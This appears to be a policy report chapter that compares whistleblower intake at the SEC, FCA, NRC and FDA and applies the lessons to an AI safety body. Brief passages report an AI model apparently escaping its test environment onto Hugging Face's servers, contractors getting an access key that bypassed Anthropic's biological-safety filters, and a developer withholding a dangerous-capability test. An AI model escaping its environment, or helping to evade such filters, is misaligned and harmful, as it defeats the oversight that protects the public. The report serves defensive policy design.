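According to Compliance Week, the public sent complaints to an SEC email inbox for nearly 15 years. The SEC replaced it with a web form and a new office to sort the complaints, the Office of Market Intelligence. The first version of the central database behind the form dates from March 2011.

The SEC's *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals* (2024) explains that everyone submitting a tip uses the same form, whether or not they want legal status as a whistleblower. The SEC's *Tips, Complaints and Referrals Intake and Resolution (TCR) 3.0 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020) describes the rest of the procedure. The sender must identify at least one person, company, website or social media account and describe the alleged wrongdoing. They can attach documents, and they receive a number as proof of submission. Contact details are optional, but an anonymous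 sender needs a lawyer to qualify for whistleblower status and a possible award. An engineer who wrote anonymously and without a lawyer, like the one at Company A, could submit a tip but would not be eligible for an award.

At least two SEC lawyers evaluate each tip, according to the National Law Review's *What happens after I submit a tip to the SEC Whistleblower Office?* (2018). According to SEC Whistleblower Advocate, a law firm's website, staff in the office that sorts tips look for an existing investigation or an earlier tip on the same subject, and check whether the conduct is recent enough for the SEC to bring a case. They then decide whether the tip is specific, significant and credible enough to send to investigators, who may work in a regional office or a specialist unit. If not, they close it and record why.

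The investigators usually start with a "matter under inquiry", a preliminary file that they later convert into an investigation or close. They have no subpoena power at this stage. SEC Whistleblower Advocate describes them reading public filings and asking companies to provide documents voluntarily. The British and American AI institutes have no stronger powers than these at any stage.

SEC staff need a formal order of investigation to compel evidence, which authorises named officials to issue subpoenas. Mondaq's *SEC Overhauls Enforcement Manual* explains that under the 2026 rules, staff send a short memo to the enforcement director's office and consider whether they will need to subpoena witnesses or documents. Staff therefore need a manager's approval, but not the company's cooperation or proof that the tip is true.

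Every quarter, the SEC's enforcement director or a deputy also picks "National Priority Matters", the cases that deserve the most staff. The SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026) lists possible reasons for choosing a case, including that it would deter misconduct in a new market, or in an established one where wrongdoing is hard to detect. An AI safety body could use both criteria almost unchanged. If a company never publishes a dangerous-capability test, for example, the case concerns a new product, and hardly anyone outside the company could detect the omission.

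Staff across most of the SEC can search the database, which addresses the problem of two offices unknowingly examining the same man. But the SEC acknowledges a drawback, which is that every category of internal user can view tip records, although staff can restrict sensitive notes and documents, and the system logs who uses it, when, and what they search for. Such wide access may be acceptable for a tip about a large bank, but only eight people saw Company A's full result, so a description of that result could identify the tip's source as surely as a name would.

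A database also works only if staff enter tips and read them. The rules required the SEC's ombudsman, whose job was to help the public deal with the agency, to enter investors' fraud claims in the system, but the ombudsman told about 300 investors to file the claims themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Former SEC Ombudsman Misled Congress and IG, Probe Alleges* (2022) reports that the problem surfaced during an Inspector General's audit. In February 2026, the SEC denied a reward to someone whose correctly submitted tip its staff had never reviewed. Sadoudi's *SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers* (2026) gives the claimant's view that investigators must have used the information because the SEC's case overlapped with it so closely. The overlap doesn't prove this, since investigators may have learned the same facts elsewhere.

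### How many tips, and how many people to read them

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them. The year before, the same two people sent over 14,000 of about 24,980 tips, a total cited by Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The total rose by 8%, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000, so anyone who planned staffing from the totals would have missed most of that growth.

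The office that sorts tips has more than 40 lawyers, former traders, accountants and other experts, according to SEC Whistleblower Advocate, whose page is undated. If 40 people shared the 2025 tips equally, each would receive about 675 a year, or nearly three every working day. Without the tips from the two prolific senders, each would receive 375. The actual workload is heavier because two lawyers read each tip and the office also handles ordinary complaints and referrals from other agencies.

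An AI safety body will probably get far fewer tips than financial regulators do, but it will also have far fewer staff to read them, and one persistent sender could keep most of them busy. The SEC can permanently bar people from its award programme if they make three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025. This penalty deters people who want money, but it does little to deter someone who sends thousands of tips for another reason.

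Few tips lead to a payment. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in the year to September 2026. It awarded about $60 million to 48 people the year before, and $255 million to 47 the year before that. The totals vary widely because a few awards are very large; in 2024 two people shared about $98 million. Even 65 awards are fewer than one for every 200 of the roughly 15,000 tips that ordinary senders made in 2025, although awards usually come years after the tip, so the two figures cover different people.

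### How the SEC pays its sources

The SEC pays an award to a source who volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. These sanctions include penalties and illegal profits that the wrongdoer must give up. The award is between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that the source should get the full 30%. It can pay less if the source took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it, and in 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay.

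The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by sanctions on lawbreakers, so Congress doesn't have to vote an annual budget for them. But the whistleblower bears the risk that the SEC will collect nothing. One whistleblower in 2025 explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped draft subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not collected any money.

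Future awards also depend on how many cases the SEC chooses to bring. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 583 enforcement actions in 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. Awards still rose in 2026, probably because they were for tips in older cases.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office copy the 10 to 30% range. They found a financial motive in only 27% of their cases and an apparently moral one in at least 87%, but rewards were rarely available to the people they studied. They also studied only well-known whistleblowers who succeeded, so their sample cannot show how many others would have come forward for money. Economic theory somewhat supports rewards, and the steady flow of tips to the SEC is consistent with it. Neither is much evidence about AI engineers, who may be giving up shares worth more than any likely award.

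### The rule against silencing sources

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication, or threatening to, breaks the rule.

In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. It had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of anyone the statement had kept from reporting, but it could act on the wording alone, so no source had to come forward and prove they had been silenced. Later penalties were much larger. In 2024, a JPMorgan Chase business paid $18 million over agreements it had asked clients to sign.

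The rule covers private companies as well as public ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over exit agreements that made employees give up any whistleblower award. In July 2024 OpenAI insiders used the rule when they asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements, which they said required staff to waive awards and get consent before talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

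But the rule protects only communications about securities law. An engineer at Company A could use it by arguing that the missing test result misled investors, which might be true but would be a roundabout way to report a biological danger. An AI safety body would need its own version. California's SB 53 already forbids developers from using contracts to stop their risk staff from making the disclosures it protects. British law instead voids a contract to the extent that it prevents a worker from making a protected disclosure. That helps a worker who knows the law, but a frightened one may obey a void clause, and the provision doesn't let a regulator fine the employer for writing it.

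### Britain's Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, instead has a dedicated whistleblowing team that receives insiders' reports by telephone, web form, e-mail or letter. A case manager deals with the source, and the team passes the allegations to supervisors or investigators without revealing who made them. This arrangement is better for Company A's engineer than a database that most of the organisation can search, but it still may not hide a source if the facts themselves point to one of eight people.

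The FCA gets roughly a thousand whistleblower reports a year, compared with the SEC's 27,000. Much of the difference comes from how the two regulators define a whistleblower. Anyone, including an angry investor, can claim whistleblower status on the SEC's form, whereas the FCA's team mainly serves people with inside knowledge from their work. The FCA sends most complaints from the public to an ordinary contact centre.

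The FCA also publishes the outcomes of its closed cases each year. It separates reports that led to significant action, such as restricting a firm's business, from those that led to smaller steps, such as questioning the firm, those that informed its work without leading to action, and those it judged irrelevant. The SEC's annual report counts tips and awards, which shows little about tips that led to a quiet correction. The FCA's approach suits an AI safety body better, because a good result may be a repeated test or a postponed release rather than a fine. After many sources said in a survey that they were dissatisfied, the FCA promised in 2023 to tell them more about what it had done with their information.

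The FCA doesn't pay whistleblowers for tips. In 2014 it and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority told Parliament that they had found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. They also feared that payments would benefit only a few sources, weaken companies' internal channels and require an expensive system to administer. That judgment is now twelve years old, and the US SEC's reward programme had been running for only three years when they made it. But the SEC's experience since then supports some of the practical objections, as it now employs lawyers to decide hundreds of award claims a year, most of which fail.

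Firms can undermine even a well-designed channel, as Barclays' chief executive did when he tried to identify an anonymous letter-writer. But the FCA's most costly failure in handling warnings happened largely outside its whistleblowing team.

### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold mini-bonds, which are loans from members of the public to a company. LCF promised returns of around 8% a year and lent most of the money to a small group of connected businesses. When it collapsed in January 2019, about 11,600 people had roughly £237 million in its bonds. In 2024 the High Court found that LCF had been a Ponzi scheme.

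The FCA had authorised LCF to carry out some regulated business. Issuing mini-bonds was not regulated, although the FCA had rules about how LCF advertised them. LCF told customers that it was authorised, and many took this to mean that the FCA oversaw the bonds.

Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, investigated the FCA's handling of the case and reported in 2020. Neil Liversidge, a financial adviser, had written to the FCA with concerns about LCF in November 2015. Members of the public later rang the contact centre, and some asked whether LCF was a fraud. Staff often treated these calls as outside the FCA's responsibility because the bonds were unregulated, and sometimes reassured callers because the firm was authorised. A separate team repeatedly noticed that LCF's advertisements broke the rules. Each time, it had LCF correct the advertisement and closed the file.

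Each of these decisions looks defensible to someone who has seen only one warning. But nobody was responsible for putting the warnings together, which would have shown that the firm kept misleading the public about an investment several people had called suspicious. Staff who did look at LCF had too little training to see signs of fraud in its accounts. The FCA ordered LCF to withdraw its advertisements in December 2018, more than three years after Liversidge's letter.

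Gloster concluded that the way the FCA regulated LCF had not let the FCA fulfil its statutory objectives. She criticised the FCA for focusing too narrowly on regulated activity, and for how it trained staff and handled information from outside. A narrow focus on regulated activity would be worse for AI, where much less is regulated. A call handler at an AI safety body who asked only whether a tip described a breach would have turned away a warning about OpenAI's research models in June 2026.

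Warnings about an AI incident would probably be scattered too. Hugging Face went to the police in July. Suppose that an engineer had also reported odd files in a package store that May, and a contractor had reported an agent on the internet. Three offices could have held one report each, and no single report would have looked like a model escaping its test environment. A searchable database like the SEC's is a good way to connect such reports, and separating the source from the allegation, as the FCA does, reduces the risk that the database exposes the source. An AI safety body could do both by letting all its investigators search the technical claims but only its intake team see who sent them and any details that point to the source.

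### Rewards and records in an AI case

Rewards are harder to copy, because they depend on collecting a penalty first. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart cannot fine anyone, so a percentage of penalties would give their sources nothing. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the SEC's programme pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million, so one violation could never qualify under the same terms. If California dropped that threshold and kept the SEC's rate of 10% to 30%, the largest possible penalty would give the source between $100,000 and $300,000, far less than the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. The EU's AI Office could support larger rewards, since it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but EU law does not provide for them.

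Even with larger fines, rewards that depend on a penalty could leave out sources whose tips prevent harm. The SEC rewards sources when it punishes someone, and by then a fraud has usually already cost investors money. The best result of the Company A tip would be that the company repeats its test, corrects its safety report and delays the release, perhaps without any penalty. The source would then earn nothing, despite having done what the body hoped. A legislature could instead fund fixed payments for tips that proved useful. It could borrow criteria from the SEC, which already weighs how significant a source's information was and how much the source helped. But payments without a court case or a fine would rest on officials' judgment, and they might attract more people who send tips by the thousand.

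The evidence is a harder problem than the money. Regulators could have exposed Madoff by asking the depository one question, because the depository was independent of him and had to keep accurate records for its own business. Company A, by contrast, ran its biological-weapons test on its own model and holds the result itself. If it rented the computers, the cloud provider might be able to confirm that they were busy that day, though probably not what the model answered. An outside laboratory that helped with the test would know more, but the company may not have used one.

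Some AI dangers do leave records outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face's servers. For a tip about a dangerous capability, the closest equivalent to the records at Madoff's depository may be a government institute's own test of the same model, if the institute was given the same version and happened to ask similar questions.

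## How nuclear and drug regulators handle tips

The SEC works mostly from records. Nuclear and drug regulators can also enter a plant, watch people work and take samples to test. Many of the tips they receive concern a physical danger, and the evidence is often in the company's laboratory or control room, as it would be for a tip about a dangerous-capability test.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles every tip under one written procedure with deadlines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has broad inspection powers, but it receives tips through several offices, and in 2021 it misplaced a warning about infant formula.

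### How the NRC takes in an allegation

The NRC calls a tip an allegation, which its *Management of Allegations* (Management Directive 8.8, 2024) defines as an unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity the NRC regulates. The claim need not describe a broken rule, and staff must not reject it as too minor. A similar definition would have covered a warning from OpenAI's engineers before the Hugging Face break-in.

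Any NRC employee may receive an allegation, in person or by telephone, e-mail or letter. Employees must also recognise allegations in newspapers or on social media, and the NRC normally trains new staff to do this within 30 days of arrival. They may not accept anything off the record. If callers will not give a name, the employee notes the number on the phone's display, tells them so, and asks whether the NRC may call it if public safety requires. This would alarm some sources, and in the directive the NRC asks staff to report any sign that the practice deters people. The EU AI Office avoids this problem by using an anonymous inbox.

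The employee should write the allegation down, send it to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days, and keep no copy. The coordinator opens a file that staff can retrieve only by its number. The central database contains no names. Normally only the coordinators and a few other officials can use it, far fewer people than have access at the SEC.

Staff generally may not start checking the claim or discuss it with the company until a review board has met. Without this rule, an official might call someone they knew at Company A to ask whether the claim was true, and the company could start looking for the source before anyone had decided how to protect that person.

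The board normally meets within 30 calendar days. It consists of a senior manager as chair, the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office. An investigator and a lawyer should attend if someone may have broken the rules deliberately. The board judges how serious each concern is, chooses how to check it, sets target dates and records its reasons. If the allegation is still open after six months, the board usually meets again then and about every four months afterwards.

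Thirty days would be too slow for a release ten days away, but the NRC has a faster route for an "overriding safety issue", meaning an actual or potential threat to the public that is immediate, significant or both. Staff alert managers, who can act at once and hold the board meeting afterwards. The danger at Company A could plausibly qualify.

The NRC can assemble senior people for each allegation because it gets so few. Its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* lists 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, about one for every hundred tips that reach the SEC. An AI safety body could copy the board as long as it received few tips.

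Over the five years to 2024, the NRC substantiated about 22% of the concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material. The second group includes complaints about radioactive products sold online, which may be easier to confirm. An unsubstantiated concern may still have been correct, because the NRC can close a concern when it has too little information to decide. The rates suggest that an AI safety body should expect to spend most of its checking time on tips it cannot confirm.

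### When the NRC may ask the operator

The review board can send inspectors, ask for a technical review, refer the matter to another agency, or bring in investigators. The investigators handle violations that are deliberate or caused by careless disregard. Before they start, technical staff must explain which rule someone may have broken. If the investigators conclude that the alleged conduct would break no rule even if it happened, they may close their case, but the technical staff can still pursue the safety concern.

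The board can also ask the plant's operator to look into the concern and report back. The NRC calls this a request for information (formerly a referral). It favours such requests "whenever possible and appropriate", because the operator is responsible for running the plant safely and can reach the equipment and staff quickly. The request letter must give enough detail for a proper review without revealing the source. The operator must explain who did the review, how independent they were, and how they chose the people they interviewed or the equipment they examined. NRC staff then check at least part of the answer themselves.

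Except in an emergency, staff would generally not ask the operator if any of these conditions applied:

1. The NRC could not give enough detail without exposing the source, unless the source accepts the risk.
2. The operator could use what it learned to undermine an investigation or inspection.
3. The allegation concerns senior managers, or the people who would receive the request, so that an independent review is unlikely.
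4. The information came from another federal or state agency that objects to sharing it with the operator.

The first condition applies to Company A, since only eight people had access to the full result. The third probably does too, because senior managers may have approved the safety report. Under the NRC's ordinary rule, an official would look for another way to check the claim.

When a tip raises an overriding safety issue, however, staff normally telephone the operator regardless of the four conditions, and confirm the request in writing. They try to tell the source but do not wait for a reply. This emergency exception makes sense for a reactor, which the operator may need to shut down that day. At Company A, it would put the source at risk when the tip matters most. An AI safety body that copied the exception would need to define an emergency narrowly and, before using it, consider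 whether a general request covering all of the company's biological tests would be enough.

A source who fears exposure can ask the NRC for a written confidentiality agreement, which it grants sparingly, usually when it could not otherwise get the information. Staff may then use a rental car instead of a government one to meet the source, and send letters in plain envelopes. Even in an emergency, they may give the source's name to the operator only if the source agrees or the agency's commissioners approve. If the NRC knows who a source is, and that person refuses an agreement and withholds information, it may consider a subpoena.

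Critics have long objected to letting operators check allegations against themselves. In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained that the NRC's directive at the time told staff to refer as many allegations as possible to operators. POGO wanted as few referrals as possible.

POGO had in mind a recent case at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 2007 the NRC received a letter saying that guards there slept on duty. It passed the concern to the operator, Exelon, which reported that it could not substantiate it, and the NRC closed the file that summer. In September a television station told the NRC that it had a colleague's video of the guards asleep. According to POGO, the NRC's Inspector General later called the regional office's actions "inconsistent". POGO saw an inherent conflict of interest in having the company investigate its own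 management. The present conditions would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, since a board could have judged that Exelon's senior managers were not involved. The requirement to check part of the operator's answer offers more protection, provided that staff choose the right part to check.

### The closing letter and pending licences

If the NRC knows who the source is, it normally acknowledges the allegation within 30 days and restates the concerns so that the source can correct any misunderstanding. After its review, it sends a closing letter explaining what staff did about each concern and what they concluded. If staff find that the facts are true but not dangerous, they must state both in the letter. If the source disputes the answer, the allegation review board must meet again, and the NRC normally replies within 30 days.

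The NRC sends no letter to an anonymous source, but the source can phone later for news, using a code phrase agreed in advance to show that they gave the tip. For the most sensitive security weaknesses, the NRC only restates the concern, even to a known source, and does not share its conclusion. An AI safety body might have to withhold its conclusion too when a tip is about a biological-weapons test.

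Checking a tip can take a long time. In 2002 the NRC set a goal of closing 70% of technical allegations within 150 days and all of them within 360. The goal excluded urgent cases and allegations of wrongdoing. Under the current directive, the NRC should contact the source of a long-running case at least every 180 days.

The NRC has a separate rule for tips that arrive shortly before it decides on a licence. Staff must judge whether they can still make the safety finding the law requires while the allegation is open. They must also recommend whether to delay or restrict the licence, and should do so at least 30 working days before the plant is ready, if possible. The licensing decision is the closest nuclear equivalent to Company A's release date, but British and American AI bodies do not license models, so they have no decision of their own to postpone.

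### Resident inspectors and chilled workplaces

The NRC stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, reports that every operating reactor will keep at least two. Their managers tell these resident inspectors about open allegations at their plant, but withhold the source's name from those not assigned to the case. Inspectors' reports address the issue without mentioning that anyone raised it, and the NRC may tell the operator that an allegation prompted an inspection only if a senior official approves.

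Resident inspectors can therefore follow up on a tip without necessarily revealing that someone has talked, because they ask about valves and logbooks every day. The UK AI Security Institute has no resident inspectors at AI companies, so a question from it about one biological test would stand out.

The NRC also tries to find out whether workers are afraid to speak. It calls a workplace "chilled" when several people, or a whole department, believe that management discourages them from raising safety concerns. If it decides the company must fix this, it typically sends a "chilling effect letter" to make sure the company is acting to let people speak without fear of retaliation. The NRC sent no such letters in 2024.

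It did find a chilled workplace that year, at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida. Allegations from people on the site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, when the median plant had three. An inspection team interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns. But a separate team, led by a specialist in safety culture, interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their superiors. An AI safety body that talked to a dozen staff made available by the company could easily miss a team that was afraid to raise concerns.

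No regulation requires a workplace where people feel free to speak, so the NRC cannot issue a notice of violation just because a plant lacks one. A spokesperson for the plant's owner told The Tributary, a Florida news outlet, that inspectors had cited no formal violations because the company was working to correct the problem. Inspectors returned in December 2024 and again in March 2025, when they found no new problems with the plant's safety culture. Repeated visits can pressure a company even when the regulator cannot fine it, but the regulator needs a right to enter the site.

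The volume of tips is harder to use as a warning sign in AI than in nuclear power. The NRC compares the number of tips across dozens of plants, adjusting for the size of each workforce. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an AI safety body could learn more by comparing a company's number of tips with its own past numbers.

The NRC is now reducing this system. In 2026 it approved cutting resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%. The NRC still describes resident inspectors as its "essential eyes and ears". But the team inspection that looked at workers' willingness to speak at Saint Lucie will take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four. The NRC has also narrowed that inspection to companies' programmes for correcting faults. Industry representatives have cited a recommendation to stop inspecting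 whether workers feel free to speak, according to NRC meeting notes.

The NRC is also reorganising the offices that handle allegations. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026), the agency planned to break up its separate enforcement office and turn its investigations office into a division by mid-summer. The NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* explains that the investigators will report to the new chief inspector, whose office will also take over most of the allegations programme. The NRC concedes that it may lose some of the efficiency of a central office, but it expects strong oversight to keep decisions consistent. Nobody yet knows how well the new arrangement handles tips, so an AI safety body that wants to copy the NRC should follow the 2024 directive.

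### Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed a problem with the way the company refuelled its Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut. Spent fuel stays hot after it leaves a reactor, so plants keep it in a pool of cooled water. Millstone's safety analysis assumed that workers would normally move about a third of the fuel into the pool at a time. They routinely moved all of it, and often started before it had cooled for as long as the rules required. If part of the cooling system had then failed, the rest might not have removed enough heat.

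Galatis pressed his managers for years. TIME's *Nuclear Warriors* describes two memos from March 1994 that supported him and criticized the company for taking so long to respond. Managers set up another task force but did not modify the cooling system. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, describes years of harassment and intimidation in *a serious accident is not just likely but inevitable*.

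NRC officials had known about the full transfers since at least 1987. Jim Andersen, the NRC's project manager for Millstone 1, told its Inspector General that he had always known about them but did not learn until June 1993 that they were a problem. On 10 June 1995 he visited the plant to discuss Galatis' concerns. TIME reports that he would not meet Galatis and instead talked to the company's licensing staff about how to bring the practice into line with the rules. The company's files also contained a draft NRC inspection report on the pool, which the NRC had e-mailed to the licensing department. Galatis called this sort of help "quiet coaching".

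In August 1995, more than three years after he first noticed the problem, Galatis and a campaign group petitioned the NRC to act against the plant. Millstone 1 shut down for refuelling that November and never ran again. *TIME* put Galatis on its cover in March 1996. The site's other two reactors shut down in early 1996 and stayed shut for more than two years while the company dealt with a much longer list of faults. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to hire independent monitors to oversee its handling of employees' concerns, and in December 1997 it proposed a fine of $2.1 million, a record at the time.

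The NRC had all the powers it needed at Millstone, including the power to enter the plant, demand records and withdraw the licence. But the official who handled Galatis' concern was also responsible for helping the company with its licensing problems, and he treated an unsafe practice as a paperwork error. The UK AI Security Institute could easily repeat this mistake, because the staff who negotiate access to a company's next model would be the obvious people to ask about a tip. At the NRC, a review board with an independent coordinator would at least have recorded the concern in 1993 and made a named person responsible for it, though the board might still have accepted the project manager's view that a licence amendment was enough.

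In May 1996, the NRC issued new policies on workers' freedom to raise concerns and on protecting sources' identities. The magazine cover was not the only cause, since the agency had already completed a review of how it protected sources in January 1994. That review did not help Galatis, whose case was open at the time.

### How a tip reaches the FDA

The FDA regulates drugs, medical devices and most food in the United States, and a tip can reach it through any of several offices. Members of the public can call a regional complaint coordinator. Doctors and patients report side effects and faulty products through MedWatch. The FDA's centres for drugs and devices take reports of misconduct by companies, and its Office of Criminal Investigations has its own reporting form. Other agencies also forward complaints to the FDA.

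Each office handles well the reports it was built for. A side effect should go to a medical reviewer, and a forged laboratory record to an investigator. But an insider's tip may involve both, and the insider may not know which office to choose.

If the FDA takes a tip seriously, it can order a "for-cause" inspection, which is prompted by specific information rather than a routine schedule. Inspectors show their credentials, hand over a notice and may enter at any reasonable time. In a drug factory they can examine equipment, processes and records, copy documents and take samples for the FDA's own laboratories. They leave the company a written list of the problems they saw. By law they can't see financial and pricing data, but they can see test data on new drugs. For Company A, the equivalent would be a right to read the biological test's logs but not the company's accounts.

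Since 2012 the law has treated a drug as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if it comes from a factory whose owner delays, denies or limits an inspection. The FDA can also demand a drug maker's records without visiting. Under a similar rule, an AI safety body could stop the release of Company A's model by showing that the company had withheld the test, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

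The criminal investigators are a separate force that can make arrests and obtain search warrants. A warrant lets them take computers before anyone deletes files, but they have to persuade a judge that a crime has probably occurred, and Company A's two screenshots might not be enough.

### Ranbaxy

Dinesh Thakur worked for Ranbaxy, an Indian company that sold generic drugs in the United States. In 2004 his superior asked him to check the data behind the company's applications to regulators. Thakur's team found that Ranbaxy had invented or altered test results for many products. The superior took the findings to directors and later left the company. Thakur resigned in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA under a false name that August.

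FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in India in February 2006, and the agency sent the company a warning letter in June. On 14 February 2007, federal agents searched Ranbaxy's offices in New Jersey. In September 2008, three years after the tip, the FDA stopped imports of more than 30 drugs from two Indian factories, but said it had no evidence that the company had shipped defective products. On 13 May 2013, almost eight years after Thakur first wrote, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

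Some of the fraud concerned stability tests, in which a laboratory stores samples of a drug and tests them at intervals, perhaps after three, six and nine months, to see whether the drug keeps its strength. Ranbaxy admitted running some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of one another, and giving the FDA false dates. An inspector with access to the laboratory's original records could compare them with the dates in the company's reports. AI tests leave similar records. Logs would show when Company A ran its biological test, on which version of the model, and how many times it repeated the test before it got a result it liked.

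The case also shows how much a regulator may need its source after the first message. Thakur helped investigators for years, explaining how the company worked and where to look. He also had a financial reason to help, because in 2007 he filed a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. He received about $48.6 million. By his own account, he did not know of any reward when he first wrote, so the case is weak evidence that money brings people forward.

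The criminal case took nearly eight years, which is reasonable for a case across two countries, but patients went on taking the drugs in the meantime. The six months before the first inspection and the three years before the import ban are better measures of how quickly the FDA protected them. The FDA could act against the products well before prosecutors were ready, and an AI safety body would likewise need the power to restrict a model without a criminal conviction.

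### The Abbott infant-formula complaint

Abbott's factory in Sturgis, Michigan, made a large share of America's infant formula. In February 2021 a former employee complained about safety there to the Labor Department, which deals with retaliation against workers. The department forwarded the complaint to an FDA mailbox for such complaints. The Inspector General of the health department, which oversees the FDA, reported in 2024 that an employee had archived the e-mail by mistake. Nobody found it until June 2022, more than 15 months later, when a reporter asked for it.

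FDA inspectors spent several days in the factory on a routine visit in September 2021. They could have looked for the faults the complaint described, but it had been in the archive, unread, for seven months. Also in September, the FDA received its first report of a baby who fell ill with *Cronobacter*, a rare and dangerous bacterium, after drinking formula from the plant.

In October 2021 the former employee's lawyers sent the FDA a detailed complaint alleging that staff had falsified records, cleaned equipment badly and released formula without proper tests. This time officials read it, but they did not interview the source until 22 December. They planned to inspect the factory in early January but postponed the visit after Abbott reported a Covid-19 outbreak among its staff. The inspection began on 31 January 2022, which the Inspector General put at 102 days after the complaint arrived.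 Inspectors found *Cronobacter* in the factory, and Abbott recalled the formula on 17 February. The shutdown that followed made a national shortage much worse.

The complaint took nearly four months to reach the FDA's most senior officials. The lawyers had posted copies to several of them, and the FDA blamed the delay on a failure in its mailroom, probably caused by staff shortages during the pandemic. In its own review, published in September 2022, the agency acknowledged that unclear procedures for whistleblowers' complaints may have delayed its response. The Inspector General found that the FDA had no adequate policy for passing such complaints upwards and no time limit for starting an urgent inspection.

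An earlier inspection might have found the bacteria sooner, but it is uncertain whether it would have saved a child. Genetic tests did not match the factory's strains to the samples available from sick babies. Officials also had to consider the risk of closing a plant that many families depended on. The delays are still hard to defend, because nobody had weighed that risk against the February complaint.

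The FDA had more power over Abbott than any American AI body has over a model developer, but it still lost months because an e-mail was archived and mail was not delivered. The NRC's five-day rule would not have stopped the e-mail from being archived, but a coordinator who had to account for every message could have noticed the mistake within weeks. An AI safety body can appoint such a coordinator without new legislation.

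The table sets these practices beside those of the SEC and the FCA.

| | Financial | Nuclear | Drugs and food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | No fixed public limit for deciding on a tip | 5 days to reach a coordinator; normally 30 to reach a board; immediate action if urgent | No limit for starting an urgent inspection at the time of the Abbott case |
| Sorting body | SEC: Office of Market Intelligence. FCA: whistleblowing team | A review board for each allegation | Several offices, depending on where the tip arrives |
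| Access powers | SEC: subpoenas after a formal order | Resident inspectors, entry, records, power over the licence | Entry, records and samples; search warrants in criminal cases |
| Source protection | SEC: anonymous awards only through a lawyer. FCA: separates the source from the allegation | Names only for staff who need them; no request to the operator if it would expose the source, except in an emergency | Usually withholds names; federal law protects food workers' jobs more clearly than drug workers' |
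| Feedback | SEC: a submission number, and a decision on any award claim. FCA: a case manager | Acknowledgement in 30 days, updates at least every 180, and a closing letter | No general duty to report the outcome |

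## Receiving and sorting the tip

Company A plans to release its model ten days after the engineer's message arrives. Suppose that specialists need four days to check the claim, and that the company then needs three days to repeat the test or postpone the release. The AI safety body must start checking by the third day, so it has 72 hours to read the message, question the engineer and decide what to do. This timetable would fit:

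| Time after arrival | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Duty officer | Reads the message and looks for a danger that cannot wait |
| 12 hours | Duty officer | Confirms receipt and sends the first questions |
| 48 hours | Review panel | Decides whether to check the claim, and how |
| 72 hours | Technical staff | Start the check |

The time limits are based on counting back from the release date, not on any regulator's experience. A tip with no deadline can move more slowly.

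### The inbox and the duty officer

The European Commission's tool is the best existing model for the channel because it lets sources stay anonymous and still answer questions. An AI safety body could build a similar inbox that gives each source a random code when they submit a tip. The source would use the code to return to the inbox, and the body would never hold an e-mail address or telephone number.

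However, the body can't alert the source to a reply, so the page that displays the code should give the time by which an officer will have answered. The form should include the most important questions in case the source never comes back.

A named officer should be responsible for the inbox at every hour, with a named deputy. The FDA lost the first Abbott complaint in an archive partly because nobody had to account for it. An AI case from April 2026 shows why tips may need to be read quickly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic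 contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A government body could not have cancelled the key, but an officer on duty could have telephoned the company in that time.

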